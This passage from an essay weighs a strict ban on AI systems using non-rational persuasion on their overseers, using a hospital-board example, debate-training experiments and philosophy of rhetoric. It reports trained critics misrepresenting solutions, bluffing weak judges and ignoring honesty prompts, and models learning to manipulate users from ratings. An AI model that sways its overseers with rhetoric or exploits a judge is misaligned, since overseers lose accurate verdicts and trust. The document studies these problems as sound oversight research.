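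Kenton and colleagues also tried two single-player remedies, and both did worse than the judge alone. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. Making the solver write in short numbered steps, which look easier to check, lowered its peak accuracy and did not stop the exploitation.

### Rhetoric from the critic

The critic developed rhetoric of its own. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It sometimes pointed out steps that the solver had in fact skipped, and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem. When it could use 150 words instead of 50 or 100, its arguments became more aggressive and emphatic, and it occasionally dominated the game.

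After training, the critic behaved the same way under two very different prompts. In one, the researchers told it to be an "honest broker" whose first duty was to the truth and to confirm correct solutions. In the other, they told it to present the strongest evidence against the solver. The prompts made no difference because the critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and the solver reached about its usual peak accuracy.

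The critic behaved worst when the judge was weakened, meaning it could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic often misrepresented what the solver had written, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge. Both debaters still used rhetoric, and the solver's replies also became emphatic and accusatory, but this did less damage than one-sided rhetoric, as the signal detection model predicts.

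In a further test, the researchers trained critics using the correct answers. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so fairly well, but one that had to convince the judge of the right verdict improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because the judge was stubborn. An opponent may therefore know what is wrong with an argument and still fail to convince the judge.

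*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same experiment, defends tolerating a dishonest critic. It compares the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Developers would discard the critic's speeches and use only the solver's first answer, so the critic can be allowed to lie if this improves the solver's answers. This defense is reasonable for the answers, but the same model plays both solver and critic, so the released model has also practiced bluffing a judge. Kenton and colleagues did not test whether it bluffs in other situations.

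### Critics that overwhelm the judge

The researchers could tolerate the critic's rhetoric only because they limited the length of its speeches. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's speeches grew much longer, and it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them somehow.

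Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which used easier math problems and different models. There, too, training with a critic made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic faced no penalty for false objections and also spoke last. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems at the start, so it had less mathematics to learn.

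The solver in the Wells experiment could improve under such a judge because training only requires the judge to accept correct solutions somewhat more often than incorrect ones. A judge that rejects 90% of correct solutions and 99% of incorrect ones still rewards correctness. The hospital board, however, has to act on the verdict. If its critic can persuade it to reject nine in ten correct warnings, the board will keep using dangerous treatments, no matter how good the system that writes the warnings becomes.

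The critic may not need training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having models write many solutions and critiques, then selecting those that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and selecting the most effective critiques instead of using ordinary ones made almost no difference. If this holds up, developers could get most of the benefit from a critic that was never trained to persuade the judge.

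In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that did not learn alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. The two results may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions and chose among at most 20 solutions at a time, whereas reinforcement learning can discover tricks that work on every question. A solver that keeps learning may eventually find arguments that a fixed critic cannot answer.

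### The limits that debate still needs

The successful experiments restricted how the debaters could argue, but did not ban flattery, emotional language or other rhetoric. Khan and colleagues limited length and verified quotations, and Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques. These rules are easy to enforce because a program can count words or look up a quotation without deciding whether a sentence is manipulative. With them in place, competition discouraged much of the solver's rhetoric without anyone having to define it. Debate can therefore partly replace a limit on persuasion, but so far it has worked best with other limits that keep the judge from being overwhelmed.

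A word limit restricts good reasons as well as bad ones, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error clearly enough. Suppose the first system attributes one ward's low death rate to its younger patients, and the second has found that age explains only half of the difference. Showing this might take a page of analysis. In 100 words, the second system could only assert it, and the board would again have to decide which system sounds more trustworthy.

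Mathematics also makes debate look easier to supervise than it would be elsewhere. Competition problems have one correct answer, so the researchers could see when the judge began to fail and adjust the word limit until the failures stopped. Most contested questions have no answer key, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from flattering or merely plausible arguments on them. They also found that persuasion carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while each problem needs its own solution. A model could therefore learn to exploit judges on problems with known answers and keep doing it on questions where nobody can measure it.

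Elasky and colleagues recommend checking, before relying on debate, that the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and that the judge verifies what the critic says. The hospital could run both checks on treatments whose effects doctors have since established. It would still have to assume that the critic and the board behave the same way on a new protocol, where the evidence is thinner and the board has more at stake.

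## The case for a strict ban and the objections to it

A strict ban would forbid an AI system from ever using non-rational persuasion on its overseers, even to lead them to a true conclusion. Unlike a word limit or a quotation check, which applies to every argument whatever its tone, a ban would restrict the means of persuasion directly. The hospital's system could send the board its data and analysis, but not flattery or an unusually harrowing story, however many patients the drug protocol was killing.

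The case for this rule has five premises:

1. Oversight works only if the judge's verdicts follow the merits of the case.
2. Overseers cannot reliably tell well-meant rhetoric from the other kind.
3. If honest systems never use rhetoric, its appearance is a warning.
4. A system trained to move people for good ends acquires a skill that also serves bad ones.
5. An exception for true conclusions would let the system decide what is true, which is what oversight was supposed to check.

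The need for accurate verdicts explains what is wrong with non-rational persuasion. The points about motives and truth are meant to rule out exceptions, and the points about warnings and skills describe benefits that exceptions would weaken.

### Verdicts that follow the merits

The worry goes back at least to Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), where Socrates gets Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, to agree that there are two kinds of persuasion. One produces knowledge, as when someone teaches arithmetic. The other produces only belief, and orators use this kind in law courts because nobody could teach a crowd about such important matters in a short time. Gorgias boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of doctor, the orator would win.

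The assembly in this example is an overseer whose verdict no longer depends on the candidates' merits. If cities filled the post this way every year, ambitious candidates would study public speaking instead of medicine, much as a model trained on approval learns to win approval.

The premise is true, but it is too weak to justify a strict ban. Verdicts can follow the merits fairly well even when rhetoric has some influence. The board can offset some rhetoric, persuasion that favors the truth can even help, and training can work even when the judge makes many mistakes. The premise therefore gives developers a reason to keep out persuasion that works regardless of the truth, but it doesn't show that they should never make an exception.

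El-Sayed and colleagues describe manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, which means that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Saving patients' lives could be one of them. This ethical argument therefore does not justify a strict ban on its own, and supporters of a ban have to explain why overseers and AI systems should not weigh each case individually.

### Motives that an overseer cannot see

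One reason for a strict ban is that overseers can't tell which rhetoric is well meant. A system acting to save patients and one acting to hide its own mistake might flatter the board in the same words.

This is a claim about motives, and supporters of the ban have to be careful to keep it one. Rhetoric can warn overseers only if they notice it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Most participants in the detective-story experiment failed to identify the rewritten side, but some forms of rhetoric, such as open praise for the judge, are much easier to spot than others.

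In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper on the ethics of persuasive AI, McKenna points out that human persuaders have some "skin in the game" because they are committed to what they say, or at least to appearing to believe it. A language model will usually argue either side on request, so McKenna compares it to the sophists of ancient Greece, whom he calls "arguers for hire". On this view, a system's expressed alarm about the drug protocol gives the board weaker evidence of real belief than a doctor's would. McKenna also notes that people sometimes lie because they have a stake in the outcome, so an adviser without one isn't necessarily worse.

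The premise about motives still holds, but the case for a ban depends on it less than it first appears, because a sincere but mistaken system does as much damage with a harrowing story as a deceptive one. The premise does rule out allowing rhetoric when the system means well, because nobody could enforce that exception.

### Rhetoric as a warning sign

Banks often tell customers that they will never phone to ask for a PIN. A customer who gets such a call can then recognize it as fraud without judging how honest the caller sounds. This only works if banks never make the call, even for good reasons, because otherwise customers would have to judge each caller's honesty again.

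A strict ban could give overseers a similar signal. Suppose that 1 in 100 reports is an attempt to mislead the board, that half of these contain rhetoric, and that the board's software flags all of that half. It also flags a share h of honest reports, either because they really contain rhetoric or because the software makes a mistake. The chance that a flagged report is misleading is then

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × h).

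| Honest reports flagged (h) | Chance that a flagged report is misleading |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 9% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 83% |

The lower rows give the best argument for a strict ban. Even if honest systems used rhetoric in only 1% of their reports, most flags would be false alarms. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would make a flag strong evidence that something is wrong.

However, h also includes the software's mistakes. If the software wrongly flags 5% of plain reports, forbidding the last few honest uses of rhetoric makes a flag barely more informative. The argument therefore works best for conspicuous and easily defined forms of persuasion, such as complimenting or threatening the judge. It works badly for fear out of proportion to the facts, because detecting that requires knowing the facts.

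The absence of a flag is also weak evidence of honesty. In this example, even if no honest report is flagged, the chance that an unflagged report is misleading falls only from 1% to 0.5%. A deceptive system could respond to the ban by avoiding rhetoric altogether and relying on plausible false claims. The evidence suggests it would lose little persuasive power by doing so.

### A skill that also serves bad ends

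Gorgias anticipated the complaint that people can misuse what he taught. He compared rhetoric to boxing, arguing that if a trained boxer hits his friends, the city should blame the boxer and not the trainer. Aristotle later defined rhetoric in a similarly neutral way, as the ability to find the available means of persuasion in any given case (quoted in *Rhetorical Argument*, 2010).

Gorgias's reply is about who deserves the blame, but a developer needs to know what the trained system will do. The comparison with boxing is less reassuring here, because a boxer learns restraint in other parts of life, while a developer may use one model, with the same habits, as an adviser, a critic and a judge. In the debate-training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, telling the trained critic to be honest did not restrain it, and persuasive skill carried over readily to new problems.

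The objection to this premise is that language models already have the skill. McKenna suggests that they are good at tailoring messages because their training text contains so many persuasive arguments. A ban on using rhetoric would leave that knowledge in place, and developers may want to keep it, since a system that doesn't understand rhetoric could not point it out in an opponent's speech. Learning to explain things clearly would also help a liar, and nobody proposes to ban clear explanation.

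The premise still gives a reason not to reward persuasion during training, because rewards turn something the system can do into something it tends to do. It is a much weaker reason to stop a finished system from telling the board about one patient. It is also uncertain how far the tendency spreads to other situations.

### An exception for true conclusions

The most tempting exception to the ban, allowing rhetoric whenever the conclusion is true, would permit rhetoric in every report an honest system writes. A system can only apply the exception to what it believes is true, and an honest system believes all of its conclusions, including the mistaken ones. A dishonest system would claim the exception as well, so the board would see rhetoric in both systems' reports and could learn nothing from its presence.

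Allowing rhetoric only when the system is very confident would help a little. If the system is right nine times out of ten when it is 90% sure, its use of rhetoric is some evidence that a report is correct. But the system could simply state that it is 90% sure. The board can compare a stated probability, unlike a feeling of horror, with the system's record.

McKenna raises a related problem with listing the conditions under which AI persuasion is acceptable. He imagines public health officials who want more than 95% of people to take a new vaccine and who use AI to persuade them. Whether this use is acceptable depends partly on whether the vaccine's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which is what opponents of the vaccine dispute. The condition would therefore not settle the argument and might start new ones. The problem is worse in an oversight process, which exists only because nobody yet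 knows whether the system is right.

This premise holds up well, but it rules out only exceptions that the *system* applies. The board could still ask for a typical patient's story, or the hospital could confirm the deaths independently and then let the system help explain them to staff. The system does not decide for itself in either case that its conclusion is true enough to justify rhetoric.

### No wording is free of framing

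The first objection to the ban is that nobody could obey it. "Ten of the 100 patients died" and "90 of the 100 patients survived" state the same fact, but the first is more alarming. The order of the findings, the choice of chart and even a flat tone also affect how readers react to a report. No report can avoid influencing its readers in these ways, so a ban on every such influence would rule out all reports.

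The philosopher Neil Levy goes further in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, arguing that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental processes whose function is to respond to them. A nudge, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan by default, changes the setting in which people choose but leaves their options and incentives as they were. Critics say that nudges bypass reasoning, but Levy argues that people treat a default or a prominent position as an implicit recommendation, and that following recommendations is often rational.

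In a study Levy cites, lung specialists read about a patient and decided whether to order a CT scan. About 54% ordered one. When other specialists read that a colleague in the emergency department had already ordered the scan, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers considered the difference a bias because the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that a qualified colleague's decision is itself evidence about whether the patient needs a scan.

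Levy may well be right about this, but the example doesn't transfer easily to an AI system presenting its own work. The colleague's decision gave the specialists a second opinion. If the hospital's system makes "approve" the default option on its report, the default only repeats the system's conclusion, which the board already knew, and a board that gives the conclusion extra weight because of the default is counting one opinion twice.

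Levy accepts that people may respond to a nudge without consciously recognizing the reason it gives them. Such an influence could be rational and still fail the test for an auditable argument, which requires the reasons to be stated. Stating them is usually easy. For example, telling the specialists that an emergency physician has already ordered the scan gives them the same evidence in a form they can question.

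Levy also defends a narrower class of nudges in *Nudges in a post-truth world*. These "nudges to reason" make people more responsive to genuine evidence, for example by choosing a messenger the audience does not distrust. The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect people's autonomy. Levy (2017) replied in *Nudges to reason* that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy in certain uses. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that a person can reason well while being nudged, but points out that a designer can use this good reasoning to steer the person toward the designer's own ends.

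Parmer's worry suggests that the hospital, rather than the system, should control the framing. If the hospital requires every report to show deaths and survivals side by side, the format will still have some effect on the board. But the system cannot adjust the format to suit a particular conclusion, and the board can get used to it. The objection therefore defeats a ban on all influence through wording, but not a ban on non-rational influence that the system selects. Someone would still have to decide when an unusual choice of words violates that narrower ban.

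### Fear and grief as responses to facts

A second objection is that feelings can be accurate. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle treats fear as a kind of distress at the prospect of something destructive or painful, so a person's fear depends on what they believe is coming. He also observes that fear makes people deliberate. But he criticizes speakers who move jurors to anger, envy or pity, and compares this to bending a ruler before using it.

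Modern accounts develop the idea that emotions can be right or wrong. In *Impassioned Democracy*, Neblo (2020) defines emotions as "felt, situational evaluations that motivate action". In his example of a charging bear, fear is unjustified if you know that a strong zoo barrier stands in the way, and incorrect if the bear is friendly. Finding a dangerous bear adorable would also be a mistake. By the same reasoning, a board that reads a report of dozens of avoidable deaths and feels nothing has failed to take in part of its meaning.

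Supporters of the ban can agree with all of this, because fear counts as non-rational persuasion only when it is out of proportion to the facts. A strict ban would therefore permit a plain account of the deaths that leaves the board justifiably alarmed. But someone has to decide what is proportionate, and if the system decides, the ban has the same weakness as an exception for true conclusions.

The board might face two questions. The first is whether the protocol is killing patients. This is a factual question, and the board's fear cannot be evidence for the answer, because the fear is only correct if the danger is real. The second is how urgently to act and what trade-offs to accept, which also depends on how much the deaths matter. Emotion can more reasonably inform that judgment. In amplification, people make value judgments of this kind whenever they combine sub-answers, so a rule that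 kept all feeling out of the process would make some of its verdicts worse.

Neblo describes a citizens' panel in Oregon that handled the problem well while reviewing mandatory minimum sentences for repeat drunk drivers. One participant gave a harrowing account of being hit by an impaired driver. The panelists then worked to turn this and other emotional stories into explicit reasons for and against the policy, with moderators to keep them from being overwhelmed. The hospital board could treat a patient's story the same way. If the story suggests that nurses missed an early symptom, the board can ask how often the same thing appears in the records. But this takes time and a structured process, and the panel heard from a person who had experienced the harm directly, not from a system seeking approval for its own analysis.

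Emotions can also protect a judge. Neblo mentions the experience of feeling bullied toward a hasty conclusion by someone better informed, and working out only later why it was right to resist. An overseer who reads 40 plausible claims in ten minutes may likewise feel uneasy before being able to say what is wrong. A ban on emotional appeals by AI systems need not conflict with this, but training overseers to ignore their own unease would be a mistake.

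The objection is harder to answer when a harm is very large. People who would grieve over one death often feel little more about ten thousand, which psychologists call psychic numbing. Neblo makes a similar point about city dwellers who see homeless people every day and gradually stop noticing that those people have any moral claim. Statistics alone may leave a board numb in this way, and one vivid case could bring its reaction closer to what the facts warrant.

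Experiments on persuasion suggest that facts can change beliefs without much appeal to emotion but are less reliable at getting people to act. If so, numbness is more likely to keep people from acting on a verdict than to impair the verdict itself. Political theorists have debated a similar problem in the work of Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who laid the foundations of deliberative democracy. *Rhetoric, the Passions, and Difference in Discursive Democracy* argues that his theory cannot escape the charge of "motivational impotence" and uses Aristotle's art of rhetoric to repair it. The hospital board could reach its verdict on the evidence, and doctors could then use patients' stories to urge it to act.

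### Restraint on one side only

Near the end of the *Gorgias*, Socrates imagines a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children. The cook reminds the children that the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them and gives them bitter drinks, while the cook has always given them treats. Socrates says there would be an outcry if the doctor truthfully answered that he did it all for their health. Socrates expects to do just as badly if anyone ever takes him to court.

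A ban that binds only honest systems could put them in the doctor's position. In the earlier model of a debate, one extra unit of rhetoric for the wrong answer reduced the board's accuracy from 92% to 76%. The ban's supporters can reply that the board should rule against any side it catches breaking the rule. If it catches a share q of violations and never wrongly accuses the honest side, its accuracy is

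q + (1 − q) × 0.76.

The alternative to a ban is to let both sides use rhetoric. If its force is equal on average but varies independently on each side, the board is right 84% of the time. The ban does better once the board catches more than about a third of violations, and it matches a debate without rhetoric if the board catches two-thirds. False accusations would raise both thresholds.

Ordinary readers might fall just short of the lower figure, judging by the 30% who identified the rewritten side in the detective-story experiment, but those readers had no help. An opposing debater has a strong incentive to point out violations, and software could look for the more obvious ones.

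Developers also control an oversight process in ways that nobody can control public debate. They choose which systems take part, and they can remove a forbidden passage before the judge reads it. The objection is much stronger in elections and advertising, where an AI company that gives up rhetoric cannot make its competitors do the same. It still has some force inside an oversight process, because training may have failed to restrain the systems that most need it.

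### True conclusions that go unheard

Gorgias offers what may be the best example in favor of rhetoric. He says he often went with his brother, a doctor, to visit patients who refused medicine or surgery, and persuaded them when his brother could not. If the treatment was right, a strict ban on rhetoric would have kept those patients from getting care they needed.

In the signal detection model, this could happen if the board dislikes reports that criticize its own decisions and so demands 2 units of apparent support when the best criterion is 1. The board would then get 74% of its verdicts right instead of 84%. One unit of unnoticed flattery in every report would cancel the prejudice and restore the lost accuracy. But the same flattery would make an unprejudiced board less accurate, so the system can help only if it knows how prejudiced the board is and the board trusts it on that point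 without being told.

The system can instead openly tell the board that the board has rejected several well-supported reports that later turned out to be right, and suggest asking for less evidence in future. The board can check this claim and decide for itself.

Reluctance to accept a surprising conclusion can be reasonable. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 surprising reports are right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the board's best criterion rises to about 2.1, and it accepts 46 of the right reports and 16 of the wrong ones. With one unit of unnoticed rhetoric in every report, it would accept 82 of the right ones and 122 of the wrong ones. The rhetoric adds 36 true conclusions and 106 false ones to those the board accepts. This could be a good trade if missing a deadly drug is far worse than pausing a safe one, but the board can make the same trade knowingly by lowering its criterion.

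Some boards will refuse to do even that. A strict ban would then leave a true warning unheard, and patients would die who might have lived if the system had used flattery. The hospital can make this less likely by allowing an appeal to outside experts or running a small trial, but supporters of the ban cannot rule it out.

### Citizens and overseers

Most philosophical defenses of rhetoric are about politics. One side of that dispute starts from Habermas's ideal of deliberation, in which "no force except that of the better argument" should matter (quoted in El-Sayed and colleagues). The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected that such ideals are less neutral than they look. She says that norms of deliberation "tend falsely to identify objectivity with calm and absence of emotional expression" (quoted in Internet: Knowledge and Community, *Deliberation as dispassionate and disembodied*).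 According to Scudder (2015), Young and Lynn Sanders both argue that permitting only rational argument favors people who already have power, including white men, over groups that rely more on emotional speech or rhetoric.

Neblo thinks this criticism misreads Habermas. He argues that theorists of deliberative democracy see arbitrary power, not emotion, as the opposite of reason. Habermas wrote that feelings seem to play the same role in justifying moral claims as sense perception does in justifying factual ones. So even Habermas, the philosopher best known for defending argument alone, does not clearly support a ban on emotional appeals.

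Bryan Garsten's book *Saving Persuasion* defends rhetoric more directly. He traces modern suspicion of it to Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant, and prefers Aristotle and Cicero. He argues that a politics in which people appeal to one another's passions and sometimes even prejudices is "worth defending". According to the Hertog Foundation's *Saving Persuasion*, one of his reasons is that the appeals that seem most dangerous can also draw out citizens' capacity for good judgment. John Dryzek's *Rhetoric in Democracy* similarly questions categorical tests for which kinds of rhetoric to admit, because a democracy often needs rhetoric to connect groups with different commitments.

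In BMCR's *Saving Persuasion* (2007), a hostile review of Garsten's book, the reviewer asks how readers are supposed to know when Garsten is being transparent with *them*, since he accepts that transparency is not always best. An overseer would have the same problem with a system it allows to be less than open for good reasons. The reviewer also complains that Garsten's orators talk to people more than with them.

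Much of the case for political rhetoric depends on the relationship between citizens, which differs from the one between an overseer and an AI system. Citizens are supposed to have equal standing, and a rule about acceptable speech can silence people who will have to live with the result. An AI system that submits its work for approval has no comparable claim to influence the verdict. Political disputes are also often about values, which no test could settle, whereas an overseer is often checking whether an answer is correct.

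Two of Young's points do apply here. First, a calm argument is not necessarily an objective one, so a ban that covered only emotional language would leave systems free to sway a judge with jargon or a confident manner. Second, some people's experiences are part of the evidence. If patients describe the drug's effects with anger or fear, a system that rewrites their complaints as neutral summaries may remove something the board needs to know. The ban should apply to the system's own advocacy and leave such testimony intact.

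McKenna's main worry is different again, because it would remain even if AI systems used only genuine reasons. He imagines a "marketplace of arguments" in which people rely on one another for the arguments on each side of an issue. AI can produce arguments in enormous quantities, but only a few companies have the resources to build the leading systems. Those companies could end up determining which arguments most people hear, even if they meant well. McKenna relied on studies from 2023 and 2024 that found AI roughly as persuasive as people, and he doubted that it would ever be much more so. More recent experiments have found AI systems more persuasive than human experts, which makes his worry more pressing, though his argument rests mainly on the quantity of arguments and the concentration of control.

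A ban on non-rational persuasion would not address this problem, and a similar problem arises in oversight. When two copies of one model debate, the judge hears both sides but only the arguments that model can think of. The hospital could reduce the risk by using a critic from a different developer or by inviting doctors to add their own objections. Both would probably help more than stricter rules about tone.

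### Where the argument supports a ban

The premises that best withstand the objections all concern a judge whose decision determines what happens to an answer or to the system that produced it. In that setting accurate verdicts are essential, the system cannot exempt itself because its motives are good or its conclusions are true, and a clear rule makes conspicuous violations informative. The premise about skills adds a reason for special care when the verdict is also a reward. Together these premises support a ban on the system's deliberate use of non-rational persuasion wherever people or AI judges decide whether to train on its work or approve it. They do not support forbidding every emotional effect or stopping an overseer from asking for a patient's story.

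The argument from oversight gives much less support to a ban that applies everywhere. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people want, and willingly submit to, persuasive techniques from services such as weight management and educational coaching. Someone who asks an app to nag them into running three times a week is not certifying that the app's answers are correct, and can see for themselves whether they have run. Manipulation may still wrong such a person, but for reasons other than oversight.

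The ban's scope depends on how developers use people's reactions, and it may be wider than it seems. If the running app's developer trains the next version on users' ratings, every user becomes a judge, and training rewards whatever made them feel good about the app. Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that a system can learn from such feedback to manipulate receptive users, even when they are a small minority. The developer could either stop using ratings as a reward or extend the ban to the app's conversations, which would remove the nagging that users asked for.

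## Weaker norms and how they handle the same cases

The board in the hospital example has to approve the AI system's findings, so a ban on non-rational persuasion of overseers would apply to it. Developers could instead allow the system some rhetoric or emotion under stated conditions, or limit the ban to certain settings. Five such norms are:

1. The fit norm: a message may arouse a feeling only if the feeling suits the facts in kind and strength.
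2. The disclosure norm: a system may use only methods that it would describe openly to the judge.
3. The sufficiency norm: a system may add rhetoric only to an argument that would have persuaded the judge without it.
4. The better-conditions norm: a message must move the judge toward what they would believe with more information and more time.
5. The role norm: a system may not use non-rational persuasion on anyone whose verdict trains or approves AI systems, but it has more latitude with everyone else.

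| Norm | (a) Data and analysis | (b) With a typical story | (c) With flattery | (d) With a harrowing story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the praise is deserved | Forbidden |
| Disclosure | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed if labeled as exceptional |
| Sufficiency | Allowed | Allowed if (a) would have been enough | Allowed if (a) would have been enough | Allowed if (a) would have been enough |
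| Better conditions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Usually allowed |
| Role | Allowed | Allowed if the board asks for it | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The table assumes that the drug protocol really is killing patients. This assumption matters most for the better-conditions norm, which could forbid any of the four messages if the protocol were safe.

### Feelings that fit the facts

A feeling can fit one fact and not another. Suppose the protocol kills 1 in 100 patients who would otherwise have lived. A typical victim's story accurately shows the board how bad each death was, but not how rare the deaths were. The board could end up more afraid of the protocol than it should be, unless the system puts the death rate next to the story.

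The fit norm also does little to rule out flattery. If the board has an excellent record, praise for that record fits the facts, though it has nothing to do with whether the drug is safe. To exclude such praise, the norm would have to require relevance as well as accuracy.

If the system applied the test itself, it would again be judging its own conclusion. A dishonest system could exaggerate the number of deaths and then point out that its tone matches the exaggerated number. An outside reviewer with access to the patient records could check whether a story is typical, but would find it much harder to judge how strong a feeling the facts deserve.

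In American courts, someone outside the argument applies a similar test. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a trial judge keep relevant evidence from the jury if its value as proof is "substantially outweighed" by certain dangers, including unfair prejudice. The rule's drafters described unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one. Because the dangers must substantially outweigh the evidence's value, the rule favors letting the jury see it.

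In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a man on trial for possessing a gun after a felony conviction offered to admit the conviction so that the jury would not hear that it was for assault. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the offer, because the admission proved the same point with less risk of prejudice. But it also defended prosecutors' general freedom to present vivid evidence, observing that "a syllogism is not a story". By the same reasoning, a reviewer could cut the harrowing story from message (d), because the data already prove that the drug kills, but keep the typical story in message (b) if it shows how the harm develops.

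Experiments with mock jurors suggest that it is hard to know which evidence to exclude. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) varied the descriptions and photographs in a murder case. Gruesome descriptions had no effect on convictions, but both neutral and gruesome photographs raised the conviction rate. A judge who excluded only the gruesome photographs might therefore have reduced some of the jurors' anger without restoring the verdicts they would have reached from the text alone.

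Keeping evidence from jurors seems to work better than asking them to ignore it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies and found that telling jurors to disregard evidence did not reliably remove its influence. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) found that judges have trouble ignoring it too. None of these experiments compared real trials with and without Rule 403, so they don't show how much the rule helps. They do suggest that the hospital should have someone other than the board read each report first and remove any offending passages.

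### Methods the system would disclose

A system that includes a typical patient's story can easily tell the board that the story shows how the harm develops. It would have more trouble saying, "I praised your judgment so that you would be less likely to question my findings." The harrowing story passes only if the system adds that it chose the worst case it could find.

A norm about what a system *would* disclose is hypothetical, so a dishonest system can claim to satisfy it whatever it does. A more practical version would require every report to list the methods it uses. A reviewer could then look for missing methods, although an incomplete list can look just like a complete one. A dishonest system might seem candid by admitting that it used a patient's story, while leaving out that it invented a statistic.

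The practical version improves on the fit norm because it can cover how claims are selected. A system that sent the board 40 accurate claims would have to disclose that it had picked them from 300 findings. The board could then ask to see the rest.

Disclosing a method of persuasion does not make it rational. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand warned believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to persuade them, the conversations were about as effective as they were without the warning. This is good news if the facts persuaded the believers. But people also respond to advertisements when they know what advertisements are for, and the board may enjoy a compliment even after learning why the system gave it.

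### A plain argument that is enough on its own

The sufficiency norm can be read in two very different ways. If a plain argument is "enough" when it *ought* to persuade the board, the system may add a harrowing story whenever it thinks its evidence is good. This amounts to the exception for true conclusions, which a dishonest system would always claim.

If "enough" means that the plain argument *would in fact* persuade the board, outsiders can test the claim. They could show the plain version to some judges and the full version to others. But the test needs many verdicts. Suppose about half of judges accept the plain version and the rhetoric shifts verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, as in the detective-story experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

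7.84 × 0.5 / 0.086² ≈ 530

verdicts on each version. The hospital has one board. It could run the test on AI judges instead, but they may not react to rhetoric as the board does.

A simpler procedure is to show the board message (a), the plain argument, and record its verdict before showing it the story. If the board accepts the plain argument, the story cannot change that verdict, though it may still help persuade doctors to act on it. If the board rejects the plain argument, the norm forbids using the story. This version works almost like a strict ban, because it forbids the story in every case where the story would have changed the verdict. A dishonest system could still fill the plain argument with plausible false claims, which the procedure would not catch.

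### Tarsney's case for stricter standards

The philosopher Christian Tarsney develops a detailed version of the better-conditions norm in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). Tarsney argues that AI systems should meet stricter standards than people do. People tolerate much mild deception from one another. A lawyer may tell a jury she is confident of an acquittal when she is not, and a carmaker may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. These habits do limited harm because people expect them and make allowances, and because people are similar enough in ability that none of them can gain too much from half-truths.

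AI weakens both protections. A system can hold personalized conversations with millions of people at once, and it may learn to mislead them without violating any ordinary standard of honesty. People may also come to trust it without thinking. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that an app could easily steer him past particular billboards. Competition may not solve the problem, because one political party might get a better model a few months before its opponents.

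Strict rules may also be easier to enforce on AI systems than on people. Tarsney cites Owain Evans and colleagues, who point out that developers can monitor AI systems more closely and that a system's freedom to lie may be less important to protect than a person's.

### Beliefs under semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney wants a standard that covers misleading but true statements and does not depend on what an AI system believes or intends. He also doesn't want developers or regulators to decide what people ought to think. If the standard only required that people end up with true beliefs, a system might be allowed to hide a vaccine's side effects so that people would reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe.

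He therefore compares people's beliefs with those they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". A person is in these conditions if they have:

1. seen all the available information relevant to the question
2. had enough time to think, given how difficult the question is

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney deliberately does not assume that the person understands the information or reasons well about it, so that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they conclude.

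A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those they would endorse in semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move their behavior further from what they would endorse in those conditions.

Suppose the board thinks there is a 20% chance that the protocol is killing patients, and would put the chance at 80% after studying everything. A message that lowers the board's estimate is deceptive, and one that raises it to 60% is not. It is less clear what to say about a message that raises it to 99.9%. That is closer to 80% than 20% is, so by simple distance the message passes. But Tarsney also suggests using a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalizes misplaced certainty. For an estimate p, the divergence from the 80% belief is

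0.8 ln(0.8/p) + 0.2 ln(0.2/(1 − p)).

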